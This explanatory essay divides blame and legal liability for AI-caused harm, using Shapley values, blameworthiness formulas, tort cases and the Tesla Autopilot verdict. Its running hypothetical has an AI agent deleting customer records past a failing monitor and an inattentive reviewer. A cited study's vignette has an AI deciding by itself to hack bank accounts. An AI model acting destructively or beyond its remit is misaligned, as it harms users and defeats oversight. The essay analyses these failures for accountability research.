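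That figure is only suggestive, because it comes from a regression on behaviour that another Claude model labelled from the transcripts. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap. Experiments that changed how the team worked give stronger evidence. In the sepsis task, naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the proportion of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. The effect of a lead varied between models, and only teams with both a lead and a written safety specification reliably matched the single agents.

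None of the attribution methods works well for an ordinary team. Suppose any one of the eight coders could have tested the whole program and repaired it. Each coder's failure to do so is then a decisive error, and the "earliest" rule assigns the blame to whichever coder happened to act first. The Shapley value assigns each coder 1/8 of the blame, which fairly describes eight identical omissions. But the shares shrink as the team grows, so using them as penalties in training would give agents in large teams less reason to check the program.

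When the team has a safety lead, the baselines differ because the lead should test the complete program, while the other coders need only do their own parts properly. If nobody tests the complete program, the lead gets the whole share. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried the more equal arrangement, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this did not close the gap in the sepsis task.

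## Knowledge, cost and control in judging a human overseer

Shares calculated from a harm function don't reflect the circumstances in which people acted. A safety lead who never tests the complete program gets the whole share, however little time the job allowed for testing. For the deleted records, the human reviewer's Shapley value is 1/6 whether the reviewer was lazy, had two thousand flags a day to read, or had good reason to think the agent harmless. Hardly anyone would blame those reviewers equally. To judge how much blame the reviewer deserves, we also need to know what the reviewer believed, how hard it would have been to pay attention, and how much control the reviewer really had.

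### What it would have cost to read the flags

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine beliefs and costs in one measure. It compares what someone did with an alternative:

blameworthiness = (risk of harm from what the person did − risk of harm from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

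Each risk is what the person believed it to be before acting. If the alternative would not have lowered the risk, the difference in risk counts as 0. The extra cost also counts as 0 if the alternative would have cost no more than the action taken. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and costs matter less the larger N is.

Costs can include time, mental effort, distress and danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob did nothing and Tom died. The difference in risk is 1, the largest possible, but the cost brings Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

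Now suppose the reviewer thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the agent would issue a destructive command, and that the monitor flags two such commands in three. The risk of losing the records was then 0.9 if the reviewer ignored the flags and 0.3 if the reviewer read them. If N is 100 and reading the flags would have cost 20, the reviewer's blameworthiness is

(0.9 − 0.3) × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.48

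If the monitor raised so many false alarms that reading every flag would have cost 90, the overseer's blameworthiness would be only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame ignores costs, so it would be 0.75 either way.

But the reviewer could have done something other than read every flag. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner score each alternative and use the highest score. Suppose the reviewer could have told the company that the flags were unmanageable, at a cost of 5, and expected this to cut the risk to 0.5. That alternative scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so a reviewer who silently gave up on the flags has a blameworthiness of 0.38, not 0.06. This seems right, and it gives investigators a good reason to find out whether the reviewer complained.

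The choice of N is harder to defend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that how much costs should reduce blame is "somewhat subjective", and the choice makes a large difference when costs are high:

| Extra cost of reading the flags | N = 100 | N = 200 | Costs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

(The table compares reading the flags only with ignoring them.)

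When N is 100, the reviewer with a manageable number of flags is eight times as blameworthy as the one with an overwhelming number. When N is 200, the first reviewer is less than twice as blameworthy. A company that wants to compare its reviewers fairly should at least set N before it knows whose case it is judging.

Blameworthiness also leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. A reviewer who skipped the flags to save time would have skipped them even if the records had been safe, and so did not intend the loss.

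### Whose beliefs count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by allowing the formula to use beliefs other than the person's own. We judge a drunk driver by the risk a sober person would have seen, even if the driver sincerely thought an accident was unlikely. Similarly, if the company had warned the reviewer about earlier incidents, we should use the risk the reviewer ought to have recognized after the warning.

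It is less clear what reviewers should believe about their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work could contain silent defects (faults that produce no obvious error). They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

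A reviewer who wrongly concludes that an output is fine because it looked fine is making a common mistake, and it would be harsh to say they should have known better. The employer has less of an excuse because it designs the job and can read the research. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work.

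Showing reviewers more of that work helps only up to a point. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), focusing on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify over-relying on the agent. A new interface reduced the time participants spent finding errors. If such an interface had been available and cheap, an employer that didn't provide it would bear some of the blame for how long it took to read the flags.

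Employers can also increase the overseer's workload by choosing a different AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. It also cites research on 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation, so many companies face this choice.

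Poor detection lowers the reviewer's blameworthiness because it lowers the benefit of paying attention. If an attentive reviewer would have recognised only half of the flagged commands as dangerous, reading the flags would have cut the risk from 0.9 to only 0.6, instead of to 0.3, and blameworthiness would fall from 0.48 to 0.24. The one-half figure is invented, and current research doesn't include a real one for a job like this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks.

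### A hundred fishermen

People's beliefs about each other can excuse everyone in a group. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so each thinks restraint would achieve nothing. They all overfish, and the fish die. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, and we can't replace their beliefs with more reasonable ones, because their predictions were correct.

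The same thing happens if the engineer who maintains the monitor knows that nobody reads the flags, and the reviewer knows that the monitor is broken. Neither could have lowered the risk alone, so each has a blameworthiness of 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by calculating blameworthiness for groups as well as individuals. The formula is the same, but the alternative is something the group could have brought about together, and its cost includes the cost of coordinating. The fishermen's blameworthiness as a group is close to 0 if no two of them speak the same language, but high if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

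They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members, replacing the harm v(S) with the blameworthiness of each smaller group. The philosopher Cooper, whom they cite, denied that a group's blame can always be divided. Suppose the engineer and the reviewer could have agreed to fix both layers of oversight, which would have cut the risk from 0.9 to 0 at an extra cost of 30. With N at 100, their joint blameworthiness is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Neither could have reduced the risk alone, so each gets 0.315. Unlike the individual formula, this method stops two people from using each other's negligence as an excuse.

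The cost of coordinating is hard to estimate, though. Friedenberg and Halpern think it may be impossible to model all the ways people could organise themselves, so they assign a cost directly to each result a group could bring about. In the case of the engineer and the reviewer, an investigator would have to judge whether fixing the oversight would have taken one email or a six-month dispute between departments.

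Their main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone thinks the bill should pass, but five members vote no for reasons of their own, and it fails. Member 1 believed that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could put pressure on the committee at a cost of 100 each, which would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Switching her own vote would have cost another 2,000. The other members' beliefs and costs differ from hers in one respect each, and member 6 differs only in having voted yes:

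| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Member's blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Switching her own vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure would have raised the chances by only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 5 | Each of the others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group total is the same for members 1 and 2 because the full committee's best plan is for everyone to apply pressure and for neither of them to switch. In some smaller groups the best plan includes switching, and member 2 is more blameworthy because she gives up less by switching. Member 3 is slightly more blameworthy than member 1, even though the group is less blameworthy, because her own vote matters more when pressure is less effective. Member 6 voted the right way but could have pressed her colleagues,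 much as a careful reviewer could report that the night shift ignores flags.

Each row uses a different member's beliefs and costs, so the members' figures need not add up to any of the group totals. The efficiency axiom guarantees that they add up to the group total only when we judge everyone by the same beliefs and costs.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

Some philosophers argue that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. But a learning machine can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so blaming them seems unfair.

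The blameworthiness formula suggests a reply. The company could not have predicted that its agent would delete these particular records, but it knew that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. A backup would have been a cheap way to reduce the risk of losing them. A gap exists only if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, or if every way of making it less likely was too expensive.

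Another argument is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible. In reply, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that each person is responsible if they acted autonomously, were a cause under the NESS test, and had a reasonable alternative that gave them a better chance of not being a cause. The alternative doesn't have to prevent the harm, so two snipers who shoot the same victim are each responsible, even if each knew that the other would shoot anyway.

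On this view, all 100 fishermen can be responsible for the dead lake. A reviewer who knew that the monitor was broken can also be responsible, because a reviewer who kept reading the flags would not have been a cause of the loss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's individual formula gives that reviewer a score of 0. Braham and van Hees's answer is better when reading the flags is the reviewer's job, but it is only a yes or a no. It also treats cost as all or nothing, since only an unreasonable sacrifice counts as an excuse. For example, a herder need not keep his cows off an overgrazed pasture if his family would starve.

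Braham and van Hees accept that some outcomes leave nobody responsible, and they call these responsibility voids. *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) gives the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Both places are equally likely, so neither friend has a better option, and neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

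The philosopher Philip Pettit gave a more troubling example. Three workers vote on whether a danger is serious, whether a safety device would work, and whether they could bear the pay cut to fund it. Each worker says no to a different question, so each opposes the plan, but every question gets two yes votes and the pay cut goes through. Pettit concluded that none of the workers is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that the workers could have stopped it by voting strategically, against their real opinion on a question. This reply is fair if strategic voting is permissible, but it would be uncomfortable for a company that approves AI systems through separate sign-offs, since the company wants each expert to answer honestly.

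*Voids or Fragmentation* also proves that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person can force any possible outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a department hires Ben over Alice and Charlie, and only Ben and Alice work on social choice theory. A committee member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because voids could let culpable managers escape responsibility.

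Fragmenting responsibility also works for the deleted records. The engineer can answer for the missing flag, the reviewer for not reading flags, and whoever set the agent's permissions for letting it delete records. A company might prefer to name one person accountable for everything the agent does, but the title doesn't give that person the power the theorem requires unless they can really control the agent, the monitor and the reviewer.

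### The moral crumple zone

Someone who holds the title of overseer can be given blame that belongs to others. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble started and had kept the reactor running.

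News coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, also focused on the crew. The plane's speed sensors had frozen and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish adds that people are bad at taking over suddenly from automation, and that their skills fade when they rely on it. In terms of the blameworthiness formula, the public overestimated how much the operators could have lowered the risk.

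Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients reported pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

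Another objection is that an operator with limited control still has some. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. But the safety driver had also been looking down instead of at the road. The crumple zone idea is a good reason to investigate how much an operator could have done to prevent an accident, but it doesn't excuse every operator.

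### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such cases. British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry. They then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, without having to make the ratings add up to anything. Between 52 and 80 people rated each of these versions:

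| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| Henry asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised; the developer had skimped on security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Henry asks for money; the AI consists of a language model and a tool that acts | 28 | 70 and 79 | – |

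Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the means, but they didn't blame it any more when it also chose the goal. They still held it to a lower standard than a person. When the roles were reversed, so that an AI asked Henry for money and Henry decided to hack the bank, participants gave him a blame rating of 94.

The unsupervised version is closest to the reviewer's case. The developer expected users to watch the AI continuously, which might have caught the hacking in time, but Henry went grocery shopping. Participants nevertheless blamed him least, and their ratings of how much each party caused the harm followed the same order: 38 for Henry, 73 for the AI and 82 for the developer. They also blamed him less than in the version that mentioned neither supervision nor the developer. Carro and Lagnado changed both at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of leaving the AI unsupervised.

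This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't refute Elish. Participants learned about the developer's failings at the same time as Henry's, whereas the public often hears about the operator first. A good test would tell people about the operator's mistake, ask for their ratings, and then reveal what the developer had done.

Describing the AI as two components cut Henry's blame from 50 to 28, even though his actions were the same. Shapley shares can shift in the same way when someone splits a party in two, so relying on people's intuitions doesn't easily solve that problem.

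It would also be awkward to use the ratings to decide how much each party should pay. In the unsupervised version, dividing each rating by their sum gives Henry 19 per cent of the blame, the AI 37 per cent and the developer 44 per cent, but the AI can't pay. If we drop the AI and keep the other two in proportion, Henry's share rises to 31 per cent and the developer's to 69 per cent. Real jurors might not keep to those proportions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies this by comparing how mock jurors allocate fault before and after the AI is removed as an option. It also cites an earlier finding that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expect developers to pay more.

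## How the law divides liability

Jurors assign percentages of fault only near the end of a tort case. The court first asks whether the defendant's wrongdoing was a factual cause of the loss. It then asks whether the loss was too remote, meaning that the wrongdoing led to it in too unusual or indirect a way to hold the defendant liable. Only the defendants who remain after both questions share liability for the damages.

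The English Court of Appeal went through all these stages in 2001 in *Webb v Barclays Bank Plc and Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust*. Mrs Webb, whose leg had been vulnerable since she had polio as a small child, fell on the badly maintained forecourt of the bank where she worked. Her doctors later advised an amputation, and she agreed, but an independent report then found that the operation had been unnecessary. The bank paid her whole claim of £165,953 and tried to recover part of it from the hospital trust. The bank's neglect of the forecourt was a factual cause of the amputation, because she would not have been under the doctors' care without the fall. The court also held that the doctors' negligence had not broken the chain of causation, so the amputation was not too remote from the fall. After settling these points, the court decided how much each side should pay.

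For the first stage, American courts mostly use the but-for test. The plaintiff must show that the test is more likely than not met, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts. The test normally compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) repeats the example of a cricket ground that needs a ten-foot wall but has a nine-foot one. If a ball clears the wall at a height of eleven feet and hits someone, the owner was negligent but owes nothing, because a ten-foot wall would not have stopped the ball.

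The Shapley value has no equivalent of the second stage. If the customer who lost the records then lost a contract, and the stress ended a marriage, someone has to decide which of these losses to include in the harm function before anyone can divide them.

### Who bears the missing share

Under joint and several liability, a victim may recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers, but never more than the whole loss in total. A wrongdoer that has paid more than its share can claim a contribution from the others, as Mrs Webb's employer did. Under several-only liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share.

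The choice between the two rules matters most when a defendant can't pay. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that joint and several liability puts the cost of a defendant's insolvency on the solvent defendants, while several-only liability puts it on the victim. Suppose separate firms answer for the agent, the monitor and the reviewer, a court accepts the Shapley shares of the $100,000 loss, and the agent's firm is bankrupt. Under several-only liability, the customer recovers $33,333. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect all $100,000 from the monitor's firm, which then has to recover what it can from the reviewer's firm. The monitor's firm could end up paying half the loss or more, although its share is one-sixth.

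In the second case, whether the monitor's share is 1/6 or 1/4 matters only to the wrongdoers when they divide the damages among themselves, not to the customer. Contribution claims are therefore a natural place to use a formula like Shapley's.

But joint and several liability doesn't extend to anyone who would otherwise have escaped liability. Lando and Schweizer point out that the rule presupposes that each wrongdoer caused the loss. If the monitor's firm can show that it didn't cause the loss, it owes nothing under either rule.

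### Brakes that nobody pressed

A puzzle in tort law closely resembles the two failures of oversight. A hire company rents out a car with defective brakes that it should have repaired. The driver isn't paying attention, never touches the brake pedal and hits a pedestrian. Neither repairing the brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the collision on its own, so under a strict but-for test the pedestrian can't recover from either the company or the driver.

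Courts and scholars have rules for harms with two sufficient causes. In an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire would have destroyed the lodge alone, so both campers count as causes. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules, similarly treat each activity as a cause if each alone would have done the damage at the same time. For harms that no one person's conduct would have caused alone, the Restatement uses a version of the NESS test.

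Unlike the fires, which both reached the lodge, the brakes never had an occasion to fail. The Restatement's rule covers competing causes only if each was "in operation" when the harm occurred, so the hire company has a good argument that its negligence never took effect. If that argument succeeded, the driver would owe everything. The same argument applies to the deleted records if flags wait in a queue that nobody opens, but not if they arrive as alerts, so a court would want to know how the flags were delivered before it let either party off.

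In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for contribution claims when one wrongdoer has already paid the victim. It assigns each camper half of the liability for the fires. It would also split liability equally between the driver and the hire company because, as with Suzy and Billy, the harm function doesn't show which cause took effect.

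### Dividing by causation, then by fault

In 2000, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, set out a method for dividing damages. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, first divides the damage by causation as far as possible. For each part that can't be divided further, it then assigns percentages of responsibility to the parties who caused that part.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver negligently hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the passenger door open, and the passenger is thrown out and badly hurt. Suppose the crash alone would have caused $60,000 in injuries, and being thrown out added $40,000. The driver is the only cause of the $60,000, while the additional $40,000 required both the crash and the defective latch.

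Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, turn such chains of events into coalition games. Each wrongdoer adds some immediate damage, but a later wrong does no damage unless all the earlier ones have happened. For the car, the harm function is:

| Coalition | Harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0 |
| Driver only | $60,000 |
| Manufacturer only | $0 |
| Both | $100,000 |

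The driver adds $60,000 in damage when counted first and $100,000 when counted second, for an average of $80,000. The manufacturer adds nothing when counted first and $40,000 when counted second, for an average of $20,000. Under the Shapley value, the driver therefore pays for the first injury, and the two split the second equally. In a longer chain, everyone up to a given step splits the damage added at that step equally. With three wrongdoers who add damage of d₁, d₂ and d₃, the first pays d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3, the second pays d₂/2 + d₃/3, and the third pays d₃/3.

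The weighted Shapley value can reflect misconduct, which equal splits do not, by giving each party a weight and dividing the amount in proportion to the weights. If the manufacturer's conduct was three times as bad as the driver's, the driver gets a weight of 1 and the manufacturer a weight of 3. The driver's share of the $40,000 is then $10,000 and the manufacturer's is $30,000. In total, the driver pays $70,000 and the manufacturer $30,000.

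This is why Ferey and Dehez match the weighted Shapley value to the Restatement. The first step, filling in the harm function, divides the harm by causation, and the second, choosing the weights, divides it by responsibility. The court in Mrs Webb's case followed the same two steps. It valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at £112,008. It then held the bank liable for all of the fall and 25 per cent of the amputation, a total of £81,947, and the hospital trust liable for the remaining £84,006.

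Skipping the first step can produce unfair results. If a jury assigned 25 per cent of the passenger's $100,000 in damages to the driver and 75 per cent to the manufacturer, the manufacturer would pay $75,000 for a latch that added only $40,000 of damage.

The Shapley value is also the only one of the four rules Ferey and Dehez consider, which include an equal split of the total, under which a party's payment never depends on how much damage earlier parties did. This is an advantage because the latch maker shouldn't pay more when the driver hits the guardrail harder, unless the harder impact also makes the second injury worse.

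The first step requires evidence about events that didn't happen, which may be hard to find. The Restatement's solution, as Lando and Schweizer describe it, is to make the defendant supply evidence for dividing the damage once the victim proves that the defendant's negligence caused some of it. A defendant who doesn't is treated as having caused all of it. A firm that runs AI agents would therefore have good reason to keep detailed logs, since without them it might not be able to show that it caused only part of a loss.

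Even with perfect evidence, the result depends on the baseline. Lando and Schweizer give an example in which two firms may each emit 10 units of pollution, but firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25. The damage is the square of total emissions, so it is 1,600. We can compare each firm with one that emits the permitted 10 units or with one that emits nothing:

| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
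| But-for test, compared with 10 units | 375 | 975 | 1,350 |
| But-for test, compared with no emissions | 975 | 1,375 | 2,350 |
| Shapley value, compared with 10 units | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Shapley value, compared with no emissions | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

Permitted emissions alone would have done 400 of damage, so the excess did 1,200. In the third row, the Shapley value divides exactly 1,200 among the firms, while the but-for test charges them 150 too much. But the Shapley value can't determine whether the firms should also pay for the 400. Most scholars think courts use the permitted level as the baseline, though Lando and Schweizer note that a court without good evidence may instead use no activity at all.

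### What the weights decide

Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and no group pays more than the damage it added. In the passenger's case, the driver must pay between $60,000 and $100,000 and the manufacturer between nothing and $40,000.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, showed that these acceptable judgments correspond to weighted Shapley values. Any weights produce an acceptable judgment, and the weights can be inferred from any acceptable judgment. The theory therefore gives courts very little guidance. Every payment by the driver between $60,000 and $100,000 is justified by some choice of weights. If the whole loss had required both wrongs, every possible division would be justified by some choice of weights.

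The fit with Mrs Webb's case is therefore weak evidence that the court was following Shapley's logic. The judgment would have fitted just as well if the bank had owed 5 per cent of the cost of the amputation, or 95 per cent. The court chose 25 per cent because it thought the hospital's negligence was "much more responsible" for the amputation. At one-third, the bank would have paid about £9,300 more. The theory can't determine which figure is right, because that depends on the weights, and choosing them is a moral judgment.

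The correspondence also fails for the deleted records. The agent and the monitor would have lost the records even if the reviewer had been attentive, so under the second condition the reviewer must pay nothing. The same reasoning applies to the monitor. The only unobjectionable division therefore charges everything to the agent, as the but-for test does. The ordinary Shapley value does not produce this division.

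Adding weights makes matters worse. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, discusses the "embarrassing fact", first noticed by Guillermo Owen in 1968, that raising a party's weight can lower its share. It happens here if we triple the monitor's weight because its maker behaved especially badly:

| Weights (agent, monitor, reviewer) | Agent | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
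| 1, 1, 1 | $66,667 | $16,667 | $16,667 |
| 1, 3, 1 | $55,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |

The monitor's share falls, and the reviewer's almost doubles, even though the reviewer's conduct hasn't changed. A heavier weight makes a party more likely to come late in the orders the formula averages over. In the passenger's case, a party that comes later adds more damage, but the monitor adds nothing if it comes after both the agent and the reviewer. Weights reliably work as intended only when every party adds at least as much harm to a larger coalition as to a smaller one, and overdetermined harms don't meet that condition. A court that wanted to punish the monitor's maker by increasing its share would do better to choose the percentages directly.

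Defendants in tort law are usually liable for either all of a loss or none of it. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that they should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. The argument rests on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers put right the losses they wrongfully cause. On this view, the hospital's share of liability for the amputation should depend on how much its bad advice contributed to it, and a worse state of mind would not by itself raise that share.

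This principle appeals to someone who played a small part in a large disaster and would otherwise owe all the damages. But it seems hard to reconcile with joint and several liability, so victims might have to bear the share of any wrongdoer who couldn't pay. A court would also have to choose among the conflicting measures of causal contribution, which put the monitor's share in the deletion of the records anywhere from a sixth to a half.

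### Incentives to take care

Economists often judge liability rules by whether they lead people to take sensible precautions. The but-for test usually does well, because a careless person pays for exactly the harm that care would have prevented. Lando and Schweizer show where it can fail.

Suppose repairing the brakes costs the hire company $10, paying attention costs the driver the equivalent of $10, and the accident does $100 of damage. If the driver is attentive, the company will make the repair, because otherwise it will owe $100. If the driver is inattentive, the company will owe nothing under a strict but-for test, so it will save its $10. The driver faces the same incentives. Both being careful is therefore stable, as the economist Steven Shavell proved in 1980 for cases of this general kind. But both being careless is also stable, and then the pedestrian suffers an injury that $20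 of care would have prevented.

This second outcome can arise only when the amounts each party adds to the harm sum to less than the total. Here they sum to zero. Under the Shapley value, each careless party pays $50, more than the $10 that care would have cost, so this outcome no longer arises. Lando and Schweizer attribute the improvement to full compensation. Whenever care by everyone is worth its cost, any group of careless parties does more damage than its members would have spent on care. If the group has to pay for all that damage, at least one member will pay more than care would have cost, and will prefer to be careful.

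The NESS test also gives the right incentives, but Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value, partly for its axioms and partly because it can count benefits. In their example, a doctor negligently prescribes a drug that would kill the patient. A nurse negligently forgets to give it, which saves the patient's life but leaves the disease untreated. If we value the death at 100 and the harm from the untreated disease at 20, then under the Shapley value the doctor owes 50 and the nurse owes −30. The shares add up to the patient's actual loss of 20, but the doctor would have to pay the nurse 30. Even if the accounting is sound, a court seems unlikely to order that payment.

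Their result applies to people who act simultaneously. When people act in turn, a later party may already know that somebody has been careless. Suppose a wrongdoer has caused a patient $60,000 of harm, and a doctor could prevent a further $40,000 of harm by spending $30,000 on a precaution. Under the Shapley value, the doctor would owe only $20,000 for skipping the precaution, so a doctor who cared only about money would skip it. Charging the doctor the full $40,000 and the first wrongdoer the full $100,000 would give both the right incentive, but it would collect $140,000 for a $100,000 loss. Ferey and Dehez accept this conflict and suggest choosing the unobjectionable division that gives the best incentives.

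People may also be less calculating than these models assume. In *Several liability with sequential care*, pairs of laboratory participants took turns deciding how much to spend on preventing a harm, and shared the liability if it happened. Theory predicted that those who went first would exploit their position by spending little. They spent much more than predicted, and the researchers attributed the departures from theory to motives such as a dislike of inequality and a tendency to reciprocate. An AI agent trained to minimise costs might not share those motives.

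### A driver, a car company and a jury

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

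In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving 67 per cent for McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* reports that Tesla has to pay the whole $243 million. If the $42.6 million in compensatory damages is 33 per cent of the victims' losses, those losses came to about $129 million.

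Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. If he paid less than his two-thirds of the loss, the victims can't recover the difference from Tesla's compensatory damages, which cover only its own third.

If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a fault on Tesla's part, the harm function is 1 for the two together and 0 otherwise. Each party's Shapley value is then one half, and the jury's percentages correspond to weights of about two for McGee and one for Tesla. But those weights only restate the percentages, so Ferey and Dehez's formula would not have helped the jurors decide how much worse it is to look for a phone at 62 miles per hour than to sell a car that lets a driver do so.

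The punitive damages don't fit the formula. Tesla's total bill is almost twice the victims' entire loss, although the jury held it responsible for only a third of that loss. The efficiency axiom rules out such a result.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. That month the Chamber, a business lobby, and other groups filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict. They object to the size of the punitive award and to what they see as a new duty to fit cars with non-standard safety features. The second objection is a dispute about the baseline for measuring Tesla's contribution to the crash. Tesla may have contributed little or nothing if we compare its car with an ordinary 2019 car, but its contribution could be large if we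 compare it with a car that had better safeguards against inattentive drivers. The comparison with ordinary cars has the same weakness as judging an agent against a typical rival.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer, which could matter to companies that adapt someone else's model.

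If several firms are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable and leaves contribution claims among them mostly to national law. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party helped cause the damage. On facts like those in the Tesla case, victims who proved that the car was defective and contributed to the crash could recover all their compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to seek a contribution from the driver.

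Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps them with several presumptions. Courts must presume that a product was defective if, for example, the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. They must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

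A presumption fills in an entry of the harm function that the victim cannot measure. This is sensible for AI systems because the manufacturer usually has the logs and the model, and can challenge the entry by rerunning the system with the defect corrected. A presumption doesn't help divide the loss among several defendants, since each will want a different entry changed.

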